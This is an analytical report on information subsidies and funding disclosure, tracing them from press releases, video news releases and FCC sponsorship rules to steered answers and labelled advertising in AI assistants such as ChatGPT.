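# Disclosure of funding and source influence in AI answers: a test of the information-subsidy framework

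## Information subsidies and the duty to name the funder

An information subsidy is material, such as a press release, that an interested party supplies to journalists, officials or the public for less than it would cost them to gather it themselves, in order to influence what they publish or decide. The concept comes from Oscar Gandy's *Beyond Agenda Setting* (1982), a book about how corporations, bureaucrats, politicians and consumer advocates use the mass media and other channels to influence public policy. Scholars of media transparency add that audiences should be able to find out who funded the material they read. Both ideas developed around newspapers and broadcasters, but they may also apply to AI assistants such as ChatGPT, because assistants too pass on other people's writing, and some of those people have an interest in what gets passed on.

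Suppose a user with a bad back asks an assistant which mattress to buy. The assistant recommends one brand, praises its firmness and long guarantee, and ranks two rivals below it. There are four possible reasons. The brand may have paid the company that runs the assistant. It may have supplied the review the assistant found online and summarised. The developer may have instructed the assistant to favour the brand, perhaps because it owns a share of the brand. Or the mattress may simply be the best of the three. The wording is identical in all four cases, so the user cannot tell from the answer which reason applies.

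A paid answer is one whose content changed because someone paid the company running the assistant. A steered answer is one whose content changed to serve the interest of an outside source or the developer, with or without payment. The brand's payment therefore produces a paid answer, while the supplied review and the developer's instruction can produce steered answers without any payment to the company.

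### How a subsidy works

The theory behind information subsidies is economic. People who have to make a decision need information, and getting it takes money, time and skill, so they acquire as much as seems worth the cost. Anyone who wants to influence the decision can make favourable information cheap and leave the rest at its full cost. The decision-makers then choose sensibly, but from information that favours one side. Roake (1994), in *Information Subsidies and the Influence of Military Public Affairs*, quotes a passage from Gandy's book that describes such a subsidy as a way of influencing what other people do by deciding which relevant facts they can obtain and use. It is a subsidy because the source makes the information available "at something less than the cost a user would face" otherwise.

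A consumer magazine that wanted to compare ten mattresses would have to buy them, hire a laboratory and pay someone to write up the results. A manufacturer can send the magazine a finished test report for free. The manufacturer has paid to gather and interpret the information, and as Roake points out, this lowers the cost for the publisher and its readers. Press conferences, briefings, media kits and privately funded research work the same way. *Four Rumours and an Explanation* (Lewis, Williams and Franklin, 2008) applies the idea to British newspapers, whose owners wanted a fairly stable number of journalists to fill many more pages while circulation fell. Publicity material helped the owners fill those pages and stay profitable.

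Earlier research gives reason to doubt that cost alone explains how much newspapers use handouts. In work on state agencies that Roake reviews, Turk found in 1986 that newsworthiness far outweighed cost when newspapers decided what to use. Roake, who was planning a study of military press offices and local newspapers, considered two opposing hypotheses. Information-subsidy theory predicts that the newsrooms with the fewest resources will use the most handouts, so a paper with its own military reporter should take less from the base because it can gather the news itself. But a reporter who covers the base regularly may take more, because the reporter needs the base's goodwill and has an editor waiting for copy.

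Many of the items that sources offer to newsrooms also go unused. *Information subsidies and agenda building* (2009), a four-week case study of a radio newsroom, found that only 19% of the items that sources delivered contributed to a newscast. The staff judged another 20% by what was printed on the envelope and never opened them. A subsidy improves a source's chances, but a news director can still reject it. No one in that role reviews the sources for each question an AI assistant answers. Software selects the pages to read, and a source that learns what the software tends to select can write to suit it.

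### Direct and indirect subsidies

A direct subsidy goes straight to the person whose decision the source wants to influence, as when a lobbyist hands a legislator a ready-made analysis of a bill. Ellis and Groll model this kind of help in *Strategic Legislative Subsidies* and show that it can suit both sides. In their model, lobbyists choose strategically when to give it, and policymakers with limited resources act strategically to attract it.

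An indirect subsidy reaches the decision-maker through a carrier (a newspaper, broadcaster or AI assistant that passes the material on). One press release can be both a direct subsidy to the newspaper, whose costs it cuts, and an indirect subsidy to the legislator who reads the resulting article.

A source that takes the indirect route gives up some control, since the carrier may shorten the material or ignore it. In return, the source's interest becomes hard to see. A legislator knows what the lobbyist wants and can discount the analysis accordingly. If the same analysis appears in a newspaper under a reporter's name, the legislator has much less reason to discount it, because its credibility now rests on the newspaper's reputation instead of the lobbyist's.

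LibreTexts' *Evaluating Information Subsidies*, a textbook chapter for people who work in the media, describes one such case. A "campaign watchdog group" released a study of the millions of dollars that trial lawyers had contributed to political campaigns, and mainstream news organisations reported it widely. The Washington Post then discovered that the tobacco company Philip Morris had funded the study and that the company's public relations firm had created the group. Trial lawyers were suing tobacco companies, so the company had an obvious motive. The findings rested on public records, and the chapter does not suggest that they were false. Readers had accurate figures, but without knowing who had funded the study, they could not tell why those figures had been compiled and not others.

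Besides figures, the watchdog group gave reporters an appearance of independence, which can also save a newsroom work. *Source Credibility as ‘Information Subsidy’* (2016) examines a more creditable version of this among human rights organisations in Mexico. They build credibility through personal relationships with journalists, standing with human rights leaders and membership of wider networks. Journalists then need less time to evaluate them as sources, a saving the article calls a verification subsidy. According to the article, this subsidy holds some promise for pluralism and accountability. Unlike Philip Morris, which acted through a name its agents had invented, the Mexican organisations earned their credibility under their own names.

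An information subsidy may be accurate and useful, and may leave the public better off. Lewis and colleagues accept that publicity material can widen the range of stories from which editors choose, although they doubt that it does so in Britain, where businesses and government supply most of it. In *Toward a Political Economy of Framing*, Gandy (2016) considers how reformers might develop and deliver subsidies to support policies against inequality. Gandy's complaint in his 1982 book was about the unequal positions of participants in policy debates. A tobacco company can pay for a study and for a group to publish it, but most people affected by its products cannot.

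This neutrality makes the concept hard to use as a detector. A hospital's vaccination leaflet and a museum's press pack are both attempts to influence people through cheap information. Someone looking only for information subsidies would find them almost everywhere, in AI answers as well as newspapers. The search is useful to readers only when it picks out the subsidies whose funder they cannot see, so the concept needs the disclosure norm as well.

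### Advertisements, bribes and the payment test

People often speak of publicity, advertising and bribery together as "paid influence". They differ in what the source hands over and to whom.

| Form | What the source gives | Who receives it | What the audience can usually see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement | Money for space or time | The carrier | That it is an advertisement, and for whom |
| Native advertising | Money for space or time, with content that resembles the unpaid content around it | The carrier | A label, if the carrier adds one and the reader notices it |
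| Bribe | Money or favours | A reporter or editor personally | Nothing |
| Information subsidy | Ready-made material | Any carrier or decision-maker willing to use it | The source's name, if the carrier passes it on |

The Ethical Journalism Network's *Untold Stories*, a report on corruption in newsrooms, lists both bribes to reporters and paid-for material "disguised as honest news" among journalism's "dark arts". Both involve paying for coverage, which an information subsidy need not do. Philip Morris spent money on the study and the group, but newspapers carried the findings because they looked like news. The forms can overlap, as when a company writes an article and then pays a website to run it.

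Disclosure rules, including the advertising law that applies to chatbots, usually depend on payment, for practical reasons. A payment leaves a contract and an invoice that a regulator can demand to see, and a carrier knows when it has received money. Free material is also so common in newsrooms that if all of it had to be labeled, readers would soon stop noticing the labels.

That convenience leaves a gap, as the mattress example shows. If the brand paid the assistant's company, a payment rule applies. If the brand posted a flattering review on a website and the assistant happened to retrieve it, the assistant's company received nothing, so it has no payment to disclose. The website might owe its own readers a disclosure, but the assistant's user may never visit the website. If the developer favoured the brand for its own reasons, there may have been no payment.

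According to LibreTexts, media professionals have a wider duty to find out who provides a subsidy and why, and to tell the audience where the information came from. That duty would cover the supplied review. But it is a professional norm, and its effectiveness depends on how much whoever passes on the information knows about its source. Reporters who believed the watchdog group was genuine could have named it in every article and still misled their readers about who was behind the study.

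### Where influence can enter an AI answer

An assistant runs on a language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. It learns to do this from training data, a very large body of text that the developer collects, much of it from the web. The developer then trains the model further to answer questions the way the developer wants. When the user asks about mattresses, the model also receives a system prompt, a set of instructions from the developer or from another company that operates the assistant, which the user usually cannot see. For a question about current products, the assistant often performs retrieval as well, running a search, fetching several documents and adding their text to the model's input. The model uses all of this to write its answer. The assistant may link to the pages it fetched, but the answer does not show which phrases came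 from a page, which from training and which from an instruction.

Outside sources can influence an assistant's answers in two ways. They can publish text where developers gather training data and wait for the next model to learn from it. Or they can write and place web pages so that assistants retrieve, cite or repeat them, a practice known as generative engine optimisation (GEO). Retrieval is quicker, because an assistant can fetch a new page as soon as a search finds it. It is also easier to trace, since a link may lead back to the page, whereas text in the training data normally leaves no link.

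The developer can act at every stage. It selects the training data, decides which answers to reward in further training, can give some websites preference in retrieval, and writes the system prompt. A company that wants favourable answers can try to buy the developer's help at any of these points. The company can also buy an advertisement that appears beside the answer without changing its text, but this does not make it a paid answer in the sense defined above.

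Gandy's theory fits supplied material well, because a brand that writes a review for assistants to retrieve is giving the user an indirect subsidy. It is a poor fit for the developer's own instruction, since it assumes that a source provides cheap material to a separate carrier. Here the carrier is itself the interested party, so no one has supplied anything or lowered anyone's costs.

Later media research partly fills this gap. Badham (2019), in *Four News Media Roles Shaping Agenda-building Processes*, distinguishes four roles that news organisations can play, sometimes several at once. A conduit transmits the messages of powerful organisations largely unfiltered. A mediator seeks out experts to interpret events, and a facilitator gives the audience a forum for its own views. A political actor has a stake in the matter and promotes its own agenda. An assistant that repeats a manufacturer's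 web page acts as a conduit, while a developer that orders favourable answers about a company it partly owns is closer to a political actor, even when the stake is commercial. But Badham doesn't offer a way to tell from outside which role a carrier is playing.

### Five questions for each case

Five questions turn the concept and the disclosure norm into a framework that someone can apply to a particular case:

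1. Who supplied the material or paid for it?
2. Whose costs fell?
3. Where, if anywhere, did someone disclose the funding?
4. Did the disclosure reach the reader?
5. Could an outsider using the framework have found the influence?

In the tobacco case, the watchdog group supplied the study and Philip Morris provided the funding. This lowered newsrooms' costs because they did not have to compile the contribution records. The original reports did not disclose the funding, so readers learned of it only if they later saw the Post's discovery. An outsider could find the influence, as the Post did, but only by asking who backed the group. Checking the figures against the public records would have confirmed them without revealing the funder.

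A newspaper that prints a handout saves a reporter's working hours, but an assistant can fetch an independent test about as easily as a manufacturer's page if both are free to read. The subsidy appears when the consumer magazine charges for its tests, or blocks the software that assistants use to fetch pages, while manufacturers give their own reports away. The interested party's material is then easier to get, as the theory predicts. The user also saves the evening it would have taken to read the reviews.

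A website can disclose its funding to its own visitors without that disclosure reaching an assistant's user, because the assistant rewrites what it reads. For example, a mattress review may name the manufacturer as its sponsor at the foot of the page. If the assistant shortens the review to two sentences and omits the sponsor, the user does not learn about the funding.

The last question is the strictest, because it allows only evidence that an outsider could have obtained at the time. Someone who suspected the mattress answer could follow its links and check who funds the websites. That might expose a supplied review, but not a private contract or a hidden instruction, because neither has a web page. The surest way to find those is a counterfactual comparison, which means asking the system the same question many times with and without the payment or instruction and checking whether the brand's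 position changes. The company that runs the assistant can do this easily, as can researchers who build their own system, but an ordinary user cannot switch off a contract. If influence came to light only because an employee leaked a document or a company confessed, the case shows that an answer can be steered, but not that the framework can detect it.

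## Press releases and video news releases in the news

Gandy developed the theory of information subsidies for newspapers and broadcasters. Outsiders have often identified subsidies in these media without a leak or an admission, by obtaining the material a source sent out and comparing it with what the outlet published. Campaigners used this method to trace video news releases on American television to the companies that had paid for them, and a regulator then acted on their findings.

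### Tracing stories in British news

For *The Quality and Independence of British Journalism* (2008), Lewis, Williams and colleagues at Cardiff University examined every domestic news item that a group of leading British outlets carried during two weeks in March and April 2006. The sample contained 2,207 items from five daily newspapers and 402 from BBC and ITV evening bulletins and two BBC radio programmes. The researchers chose the "top end" of British journalism because they expected to find the least ready-made material there.

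For each item, the team looked for a press release, news agency story or report from another outlet on the same subject. When they found one, they judged how much of the published item depended on it. This took a long time because journalists rarely mentioned the handouts they had used. A report in The Times about the award of a George Cross repeated a Ministry of Defence press release almost word for word. A Daily Mail article on a hay fever vaccine reproduced a release from the drug company Cytos and added nothing original.

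| How much of the item came from publicity material | Newspapers | Broadcast |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 10% | 10% |
| Most of it | 9% | 7% |
| Some, mixed with other information | 11% | 14% |
| A little, with most from elsewhere | 11% | 21% |
| Probably some, but the team could not find the material | 13% | 6% |
| No evidence of any | 46% | 42% |

About 19% of newspaper items and 17% of broadcast items came wholly or mainly from publicity material. The share was highest for health stories, at 37%. The totals rise to 60% for newspapers and 34% for broadcast when they include stories taken from other media and copy from news agencies, which sell stories to many outlets. Readers could seldom tell this from the bylines, since 72% of newspaper items carried a journalist's name and only 1% credited an agency.

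Publicity material often reached newspapers through a news agency. Of the 259 stories that seemed to rest wholly on publicity material, 47% closely matched agency copy. A newspaper could therefore print a company's words without having seen the company's release, and readers would see the company's name only if both the agency and the newspaper kept it in.

Lewis and colleagues warn that their tracing probably missed a good deal of publicity. Mark Borkowski, a publicist who was promoting the television presenter Noel Edmonds, told them that mass press releases no longer worked well and that he preferred to pass short sound-bites to journalists he knew, which leaves no document to find. Political stories contained less identifiable publicity than any other kind, but this may only be because political briefings leave fewer traces.

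Matching text is also not proof of copying, because two reporters who use the same sources may write down the same quotations. The team thought this unlikely to explain most of the overlap with agency copy, since journalists usually read that copy before they write. The study found that subsidised material was common in British news, but it did not measure how often readers were unable to tell who had supplied it. An article that copies Cytos's release, for example, may still name Cytos, in which case readers can see whose vaccine it is.

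### What newsrooms threw away

The Cardiff team studied items that had already made it into the news, while Berkowitz (1989), in *Information Subsidy and Agenda-Building in Local Television News*, studied the mail a newsroom received. Berkowitz spent four weeks at a television station in Indianapolis, watching assignment editors and producers sort press releases, invitations, press kits and offers of videotape, and saving everything they discarded. They kept 22% of the items at this first sorting, and those still had to compete for a place in a newscast. The radio newsroom described earlier was about as selective.

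The staff most often kept items from non-profit organisations and interest groups, and least often those from government and business. In the Cardiff study, business supplied 38% of the publicity material that newspapers used, and charities and campaign groups only 11%. These findings can both be true, because Berkowitz measured how often each type of source succeeded, while the Cardiff team measured each source's share of the material used. If companies send 1,000 releases and newsrooms use a tenth of them, 100 get into the news, twice as many as from charities that send 100 and have half used. The studies also come from different countries and decades, so the difference may have other causes.

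Local relevance and a concrete event to film seemed to matter most in Indianapolis. Both make an item useful to the newsroom, and an item can have both regardless of who paid for it. The journal version of *Information Subsidy and Agenda-Building in Local Television News* contrasts the relationship between journalists and local sources with the haphazard efforts of distant sources to get onto the local agenda.

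Some carriers scrutinise material as well as selecting it. Lewis and colleagues describe a survey that the online finance company Easymoney commissioned to publicise its mortgages. According to the survey, young people were becoming more impatient. Newspapers repeated the press release fairly uncritically. The BBC radio programme *Today* invited the owner of the "Easy" brand to debate the survey with a psychologist, who criticised both its findings and the use of hasty research for publicity.

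### Films made to look like news

A video news release is a publicity film made to look like a television news report. A public relations firm produces it for a client and offers it free to stations, often with a script. The firm normally names the client in its messages to newsrooms and in opening or closing frames not meant for broadcast. The newsroom can therefore see who paid, but viewers find out only if the station tells them.

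*Fake TV News* (Farsetta and Price, 2006) tracked 36 video news releases over ten months for the Center for Media and Democracy, an American group that campaigns against hidden publicity. In total, 77 stations aired the releases, or related interviews that the clients had arranged, 98 times. No station named the client. Two partly disclosed the source. One named the public relations firm but not the car maker behind the film, and the other said only that "vendors" at a trade show had provided an interview. Of the 49 clients, 47 were corporations.

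The stations aired the films themselves 87 times, 31 times in full. They added their own footage or information only seven times. But they put their own graphics on every film, and in more than 60% of the broadcasts a staff member replaced the publicist's narration. A Miami station did this with a film about keeping employees, which the consulting firm Towers Perrin had paid for. The broadcast matched the original shot for shot, and the station's reporter read the publicist's script word for word.

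The funder's identity was obviously relevant to the advice that some of the films gave viewers. In one, a technology expert who called herself the "Internet Mom" recommended children's gifts from Panasonic, Namco and Techno Source, the three companies that had paid for the film. She also warned parents about two products from the sponsors' competitors. Three stations aired a film about a prescription skin cream but cut the safety warnings that federal rules had required the manufacturer to include, which made their versions less balanced than the original publicity.

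Farsetta and Price could identify the films in newscasts because they had the originals for comparison. The newscasts used the same pictures and often the same sentences, even when the voice and graphics were new. Material accompanying the originals named the client, so the researchers could also identify the funder when they found a match. Viewers had only the newscast, so they had "no foolproof method" of telling whether it used one of the films. A promotional tone would not have been enough evidence, because some unsponsored television news is also promotional.

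The 36 releases were about 1% of those on offer, and the researchers chose many of them because they seemed more newsworthy than the rest. The results therefore cannot show how often stations used video news releases in general. Stations of every size used the releases without naming the client, including 13 stations in the ten largest television markets.

Farsetta and Price (2006) checked whether the publicity had changed anything in a follow-up study, *Still Not the News*. They tracked another 109 releases between April and October 2006 and found 54 broadcasts that used them. Forty-eight of the broadcasts had no disclosure, and in the other six it was brief and often ambiguous. By then one public relations firm, D S Simon Productions, had begun to put the client's name in its films, both in on-screen text and in the narrator's closing words. Twelve of the 15 newscasts that used footage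 from these films left the client's name out. One station made only one cut to a full-length film, and that cut removed the label.

Matching a newscast to a film identifies only the client named in the film, and another organization may fund or run that client. A station in Mississippi aired a film that ridiculed the idea of a link between global warming and increased hurricane activity. The named funder was TCS Daily, a website then published by the lobbying firm DCI Group, whose clients included the oil company ExxonMobil. Comparing the film with the newscast would have identified the website, but finding the firm and its clients took a separate inquiry, as did finding that Philip Morris funded the watchdog group.

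### The American disclosure rule

American stations already had a legal duty to name sponsors. Under Section 317 of the Communications Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications*, a station that receives money, a service or anything else of value for airing something must announce, at the time of the broadcast, who paid for the material or furnished it. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses stations, enforces the rule. In its *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2011) to the New Jersey station WMGM, the FCC justifies the rule by the audience's right to know who is trying to persuade them.

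The duty also extends to people outside the station. The FCC says that anyone who pays to have something included in a programme, and anyone who accepts such a payment, must disclose it so that the station can make its announcement. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the station must use "reasonable diligence" to get the necessary information from its employees and the people it deals with directly.

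A station need not announce material supplied free, or for a nominal charge, for use in a broadcast. This exception ends when the supplier provides the material in return for identifying a product, brand or person more than its use reasonably requires. When Congress adopted this wording in 1960, it gave the example of a bus company that supplies stations with a free travel film. If the film never shows the company's buses, or shows one fleetingly on a highway, the station need not make an announcement. If a bus appears out of proportion to the subject, the station must name the company, because it implicitly agreed to publicise the company by using the film.

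The law therefore accepts most information subsidies and requires disclosure when a brand becomes too prominent. This test misses sources that can profit without being named. For example, a mattress manufacturer could supply a film about back pain that mentions no brand but still leads viewers to buy mattresses.

Political material is subject to a stricter rule. Section 317 allows the FCC to require an announcement when someone supplies film, scripts or other material free as an inducement to air a political programme or a discussion of a controversial issue, even if no brand appears. This rule suits material such as the film on global warming, which promoted an argument rather than a product. The FCC first adopted a rule of this kind in 1944, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation. The FCC also treats paid political content more harshly. Lerman Senter's *FCC Enforcement of Sponsorship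 Identification Rules* describes a low-power station that paid a $60,000 penalty over interviews whose guests had secretly paid to appear. The FCC considered the failure to disclose payments by political candidates particularly egregious.

### The Comcast fines

On 21 September 2006, CN8, a regional cable network owned by Comcast, ran a consumer segment about non-prescription sleep aids. It featured only one, Nelson's Rescue Sleep, and used parts of a video that D S Simon Productions had made for the brand. CN8 did not tell viewers where the video came from. Two campaign groups, the Center for Media and Democracy and Free Press, complained to the FCC that November.

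The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2007) proposed fining Comcast $4,000, the standard amount, under a rule for cable operators that closely follows section 317. Such a notice allows the company to respond before the fine becomes final. Comcast admitted that it had aired the film without identifying the sponsor, but argued that section 317 covers broadcasting and not cable. The FCC said it had already settled that question and would not reopen it. Comcast also argued that no one had paid it or promised it anything for using the film.

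The FCC answered that the lack of payment did not by itself exempt Comcast from disclosure. The exception for free material protects only "fleeting or transient" references to products, and the segment was full of pictures and mentions of Rescue Sleep, including a suggestion that it might be what viewers with trouble sleeping were looking for. Comcast had edited the film, but it still focused on the brand.

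Five days later, in another *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2007), the FCC proposed fining Comcast a further $16,000 for four more segments, which used films made for General Mills, Allstate and the software company Trend Micro. This time it stated explicitly that each film was itself the "valuable consideration" that Comcast had received. TV Technology's *FCC tightens rules on fake news* called this the first such finding. The finding meant that a station could no longer argue that it had to disclose only what it had been paid to air. The reasoning is close to Gandy's, since it treats ready-made material as valuable to the carrier that uses it.

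The FCC also compared the original Trend Micro film, which the Center for Media and Democracy had put online, with the version Comcast submitted. The original included the words "Video provided by Trend Micro", which someone had apparently edited out before the broadcast.

Comcast faced a fine before any other company, partly because of a deadline. The FCC's chairman said that the television stations had agreed to waive a one-year limit on the investigation but Comcast had not, so the agency had to act against Comcast or drop the complaints (Eggerton, *Comcast Spotlight*). A company spokeswoman told the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press that Comcast would contest the $4,000 fine, arguing that it had received nothing of value (*FCC fines cable station for 'fake news'*, 2007). A footnote in the FCC's 2011 notice to WMGM records the $16,000 as paid but does not mention the $4,000.

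The fines were small for Comcast. Columbia Journalism Review's *Wrist?* (2007) compared the first with the company's eleven-figure annual revenue. It also reported that the Center for Media and Democracy was concerned about the FCC's reasoning and hoped the agency did not mean to excuse stations from disclosing a film that showed a product label only two or three times.

The FCC took much longer to act on the stations that had waived the deadline. In March 2011, more than four years after the complaints, it proposed fines of $4,000 each for WMGM and the Minneapolis station KMSP. The KMSP film was about convertibles. MPR News' *FCC hits KMSP with $4K fine over video news release* (2011) reports that it showed only General Motors cars and included an interview with one of the company's executives. KMSP argued that using the film was no different from using a press release. According to Davis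 Wright Tremaine's *FCC Confirms $4,000 Fine for Televising Video News Release* (2011), the FCC replied that a press release is also exempt from the rule only if its references to brands are fleeting.

WMGM told viewers that a local hospital sponsored its health segment, but did not say that the film it then showed came from the maker of the cold remedy Zicam. In the film, a doctor recommended Zicam by name. The FCC thought that naming the hospital might have made the confusion worse, because viewers could have taken the doctor's recommendation for the hospital's advice.

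### Why outsiders could identify the source

All five of the framework's questions have clear answers for the sleep-aid segment. The brand supplied the material through D S Simon Productions. Comcast paid the video service CNN Newsource a licence fee for access, but saved the cost of filming the material itself. Public relations firms normally told newsrooms who the client was, but no disclosure reached CN8's viewers. Outsiders discovered the influence without help from an employee or a leaked contract.

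They could do so because every station received the same pictures and script, and enough of these remained after editing to allow a comparison. Borkowski's conversations with journalists provided no such shared material. An AI assistant that summarises a web page in its own words also leaves much less to compare, even if it relies entirely on the page. Matching is still possible in training data, where documents can keep their original wording.

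The broadcast was also public, and CN8's viewers all saw the same segment, so one recording was enough to establish what they had seen. An AI assistant writes a separate answer for each user and may word it differently when the same user asks again, so a saved answer is evidence of what one person received on one occasion.

The comparison could not show whether Comcast had been paid to use the film. To find out, the FCC needed the power to demand an explanation. Stations hold licences from the agency and have a legal duty to identify sponsors, and Comcast answered the FCC's questions although it denied that the duty applied to cable. In its reply, Comcast confirmed the broadcasts, included the edited segments and described its dealings with the supplier. But the FCC sent those questions only after the campaign groups had made the comparison and filed a complaint.

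## Labelled advertisements in ChatGPT and the law on recognisable advertising

Advertisements in ChatGPT carry the disclosure that CN8's sleep-aid segment lacked. OpenAI places them below the answer, marks them as sponsored and names the advertiser. It also promises that advertisers' money does not affect the answer, but users cannot see whether that is true.

### Who sees the advertisements

OpenAI announced on 16 January 2026 that it planned to show advertisements in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) says that an advertisement would appear at the bottom of an answer when a sponsored product was relevant to the conversation. The company began testing the advertisements on 9 February with logged-in American adults who used the free version or Go, an $8-a-month subscription. Its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) gives the example of someone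 looking for recipes who sees an advertisement for meal kits.

By the end of August, the test had grown into a business bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). On 21 October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported a total of more than 100,000 advertisers so far and 89 countries. ChatGPT had over 1.2 billion weekly users by then, though not all of them see advertisements.

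According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, advertisements appear only on the Free and Go plans, and not in accounts that OpenAI believes belong to people under 18. Free users can turn advertisements off if they accept fewer messages and lose some tools, such as image generation. To avoid advertisements, Go subscribers must either move to a more expensive plan or return to the Free plan and turn them off there.

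OpenAI has also relaxed some of its early limits on where advertisements appear. In February it did not show them to logged-out users or after ChatGPT had generated an image, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI begins testing ads in ChatGPT in the US*. Logged-out users may now see advertisements, according to the help page. In October, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced a visual format that fills the screen space while a user waits for an image. Temporary Chats, which do not use ChatGPT's memory of the user, still have no advertisements.

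OpenAI's advertising documents describe the precautions one would take against native advertising. The version of *Ads in ChatGPT* written for advertisers lists what each advertisement contains: the advertiser's name and logo, a headline, a short description, a picture and a link. Users can open a menu to find out why they are seeing the advertisement. *Ad policies* (2026) bans advertisements that imitate ChatGPT's appearance or voice closely enough for users to mistake them for part of the product.

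### How OpenAI chooses an advertisement

An advertiser sets a maximum bid and pays for views or clicks. OpenAI recommends starting at $3 to $5 a click. The advertiser can supply "context hints" describing conversations where its product might be relevant, but these do not guarantee placement in any particular one. Large agencies such as Omnicom and WPP can buy on a client's behalf, but OpenAI's system still makes every delivery decision, according to OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*.

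When the test began, OpenAI said it would show the most relevant advertiser first. Its help page now mentions bids as well as relevance. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) describes the system as a relevance-weighted, second-price auction, based on OpenAI's documentation. In a textbook auction of this kind, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up.

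Suppose mattress brand A bids $4 a click with a relevance score of 0.9, and brand B bids $5 with a score of 0.6. Brand A's weighted bid is 3.6 and brand B's is 3.0, so brand A wins even though it bid less. It pays 3.0 divided by 0.9, or about $3.33 a click. OpenAI has not published its weights in its help pages, where it says only that it considers "a combination of factors".

Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that OpenAI uses a custom language model to interpret what the user wants over several turns of conversation, run the auction and place the advertisement. This is consistent with OpenAI's statement that advertisements run on "separate systems from our chat model", which writes the answers.

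The conversation used to select advertisements can include ChatGPT's replies. If ChatGPT recommends brand A's mattress, brand A's advertisement may become more relevant and so more likely to appear underneath. A user who sees praise for a brand directly above its advertisement might reasonably suspect that the brand paid for the praise, but an honest answer followed by a well-matched advertisement could produce the same screen.

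### Health and finance

In January OpenAI said advertisements could not appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". It narrowed this restriction in April, when it stopped excluding conversations about medical, legal and financial advice by default. The rules updated on 20 November still exclude conversations in which someone reveals a sensitive health condition, serious financial hardship, grief or loneliness. OpenAI takes into account how central the subject is and whether the user has disclosed a sensitive personal situation, so a passing reference may not keep advertisements away.

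OpenAI's rules could allow or forbid an advertisement to the mattress buyer with a bad back, depending on what the buyer writes. A question about firm mattresses that mentions a stiff back looks like ordinary shopping. If the buyer goes on to describe a spinal disease and months without sleep, the rules seem to forbid an advertisement. Software makes most of these judgements, and OpenAI accepts that the software will sometimes be wrong.

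OpenAI has also widened the range of companies that can advertise. It began admitting more financial brands in May, according to Marketing Brew's *ChatGPT is making room for ads from regulated verticals*. American advertisers that OpenAI approves case by case can now promote credit cards, mortgages, personal loans and investment services, as well as dental care, hospitals, dietary supplements and health insurance. OpenAI refuses advertisements for debt settlement and experimental treatments, and mostly refuses health and financial advertisers outside the United States.

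It may also accept "disease awareness campaigns" that do not argue for a policy. Such a campaign can encourage people to seek treatment without naming the product its funder sells, much like the unbranded film about back pain discussed under the American broadcasting rule. In ChatGPT, the advertiser's name would at least appear beside the message.

The search-software company SE Ranking found advertisements on 28.69% of the commercial healthcare prompts it tried, as Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* reported in August. Because the figure covers only commercial prompts, it does not show how often advertisements appear when people tell ChatGPT about an illness.

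Political advertising and government advertising, including public service announcements, remain forbidden. A government therefore cannot buy a labelled advertisement below an answer, but it can publish web pages for ChatGPT to retrieve.

### Conversations with an advertiser's agent

On 16 September, OpenAI announced a test of Sponsored Agents in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. A user who clicks on an advertisement can start a conversation with the advertiser's sponsored AI agent. A mattress brand's agent might answer questions about firmness or delivery and then send the user to the brand's website. 최 (2026) reports in a Korean news article, *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험*, that the test involves some American advertisers. OpenAI labels these conversations as advertising and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's own answers and the user's earlier chats.

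OpenAI's *Ad Tools Terms* (2026), published on 10 November, describe a "Business Agent" as an AI-generated representative of the advertiser. Advertisers can supply OpenAI's advertising tools with materials such as sales scripts and guidelines on tone. A sponsored agent's funding is thus disclosed, but its advice can still be one-sided, like that of a salesperson wearing a company badge. A user who knows this can give its advice less weight, but may forget the label at the top during a long conversation in a familiar interface.

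The same terms allow OpenAI's tools to tailor an advertisement's text to the user's conversation. Tailored advertisements are harder to collect and compare than video news releases, although their labels make them easy to recognise.

### The promise about answers

OpenAI promises that advertisers cannot "shape, rank, or alter" ChatGPT's responses, and that by default ChatGPT has no access to the advertisements a user receives. If the chat model never receives the advertisement or the bid, neither can affect the wording of its answer.

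The user controls one exception. Selecting "Ask ChatGPT" on an advertisement shares it with the model, and ChatGPT may refer to that conversation in later chats if the user has turned on the relevant setting. OpenAI says advertisers do not influence what ChatGPT says about these advertisements either.

As evidence that its test succeeded, OpenAI reported in March "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said that few users dismissed the advertisements. These results do not show whether OpenAI kept its promise that answers are independent of advertising, because trust could also stay the same if advertising influenced the answers and users did not notice.

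Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026), in the Brookings Institution article *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, examine who sees advertisements on the free and low-cost tiers in a large-scale analysis. Such an analysis could show whether some groups see more advertisements than others. Showing what an answer would have been without the advertiser's money requires a counterfactual comparison, which a record of who saw an advertisement cannot provide by itself.

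Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, raised the problem before the test began. In letters dated 22 January 2026 and published by Senator Markey's office (2026), he asked the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, to explain their plans by 12 February. Markey acknowledged that putting advertisements below answers was an important safeguard, but he was also concerned about payments that would produce no visible advertisement. An advertiser could pay a developer to train its model more heavily on certain commercial content, and users might never learn of it.

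Markey asked both companies whether they had made, or planned to make, any commercial agreement for advertising that would influence how their chatbots were trained or recommended products. He also asked them to commit not to make such agreements without clear disclosure, and to explain how they would check that their disclosures worked.

OpenAI addresses some of his questions on its public pages. It explains who sees advertisements and how to opt out, and it says that advertisers do not influence answers. The company is less clear about his concern that a conversation about a personal crisis might affect the advertisements a user sees later. It says that advertisers never receive sensitive information about users, but OpenAI's own system might still use that information to select advertisements, since the system may draw on past chats when personalisation is on.

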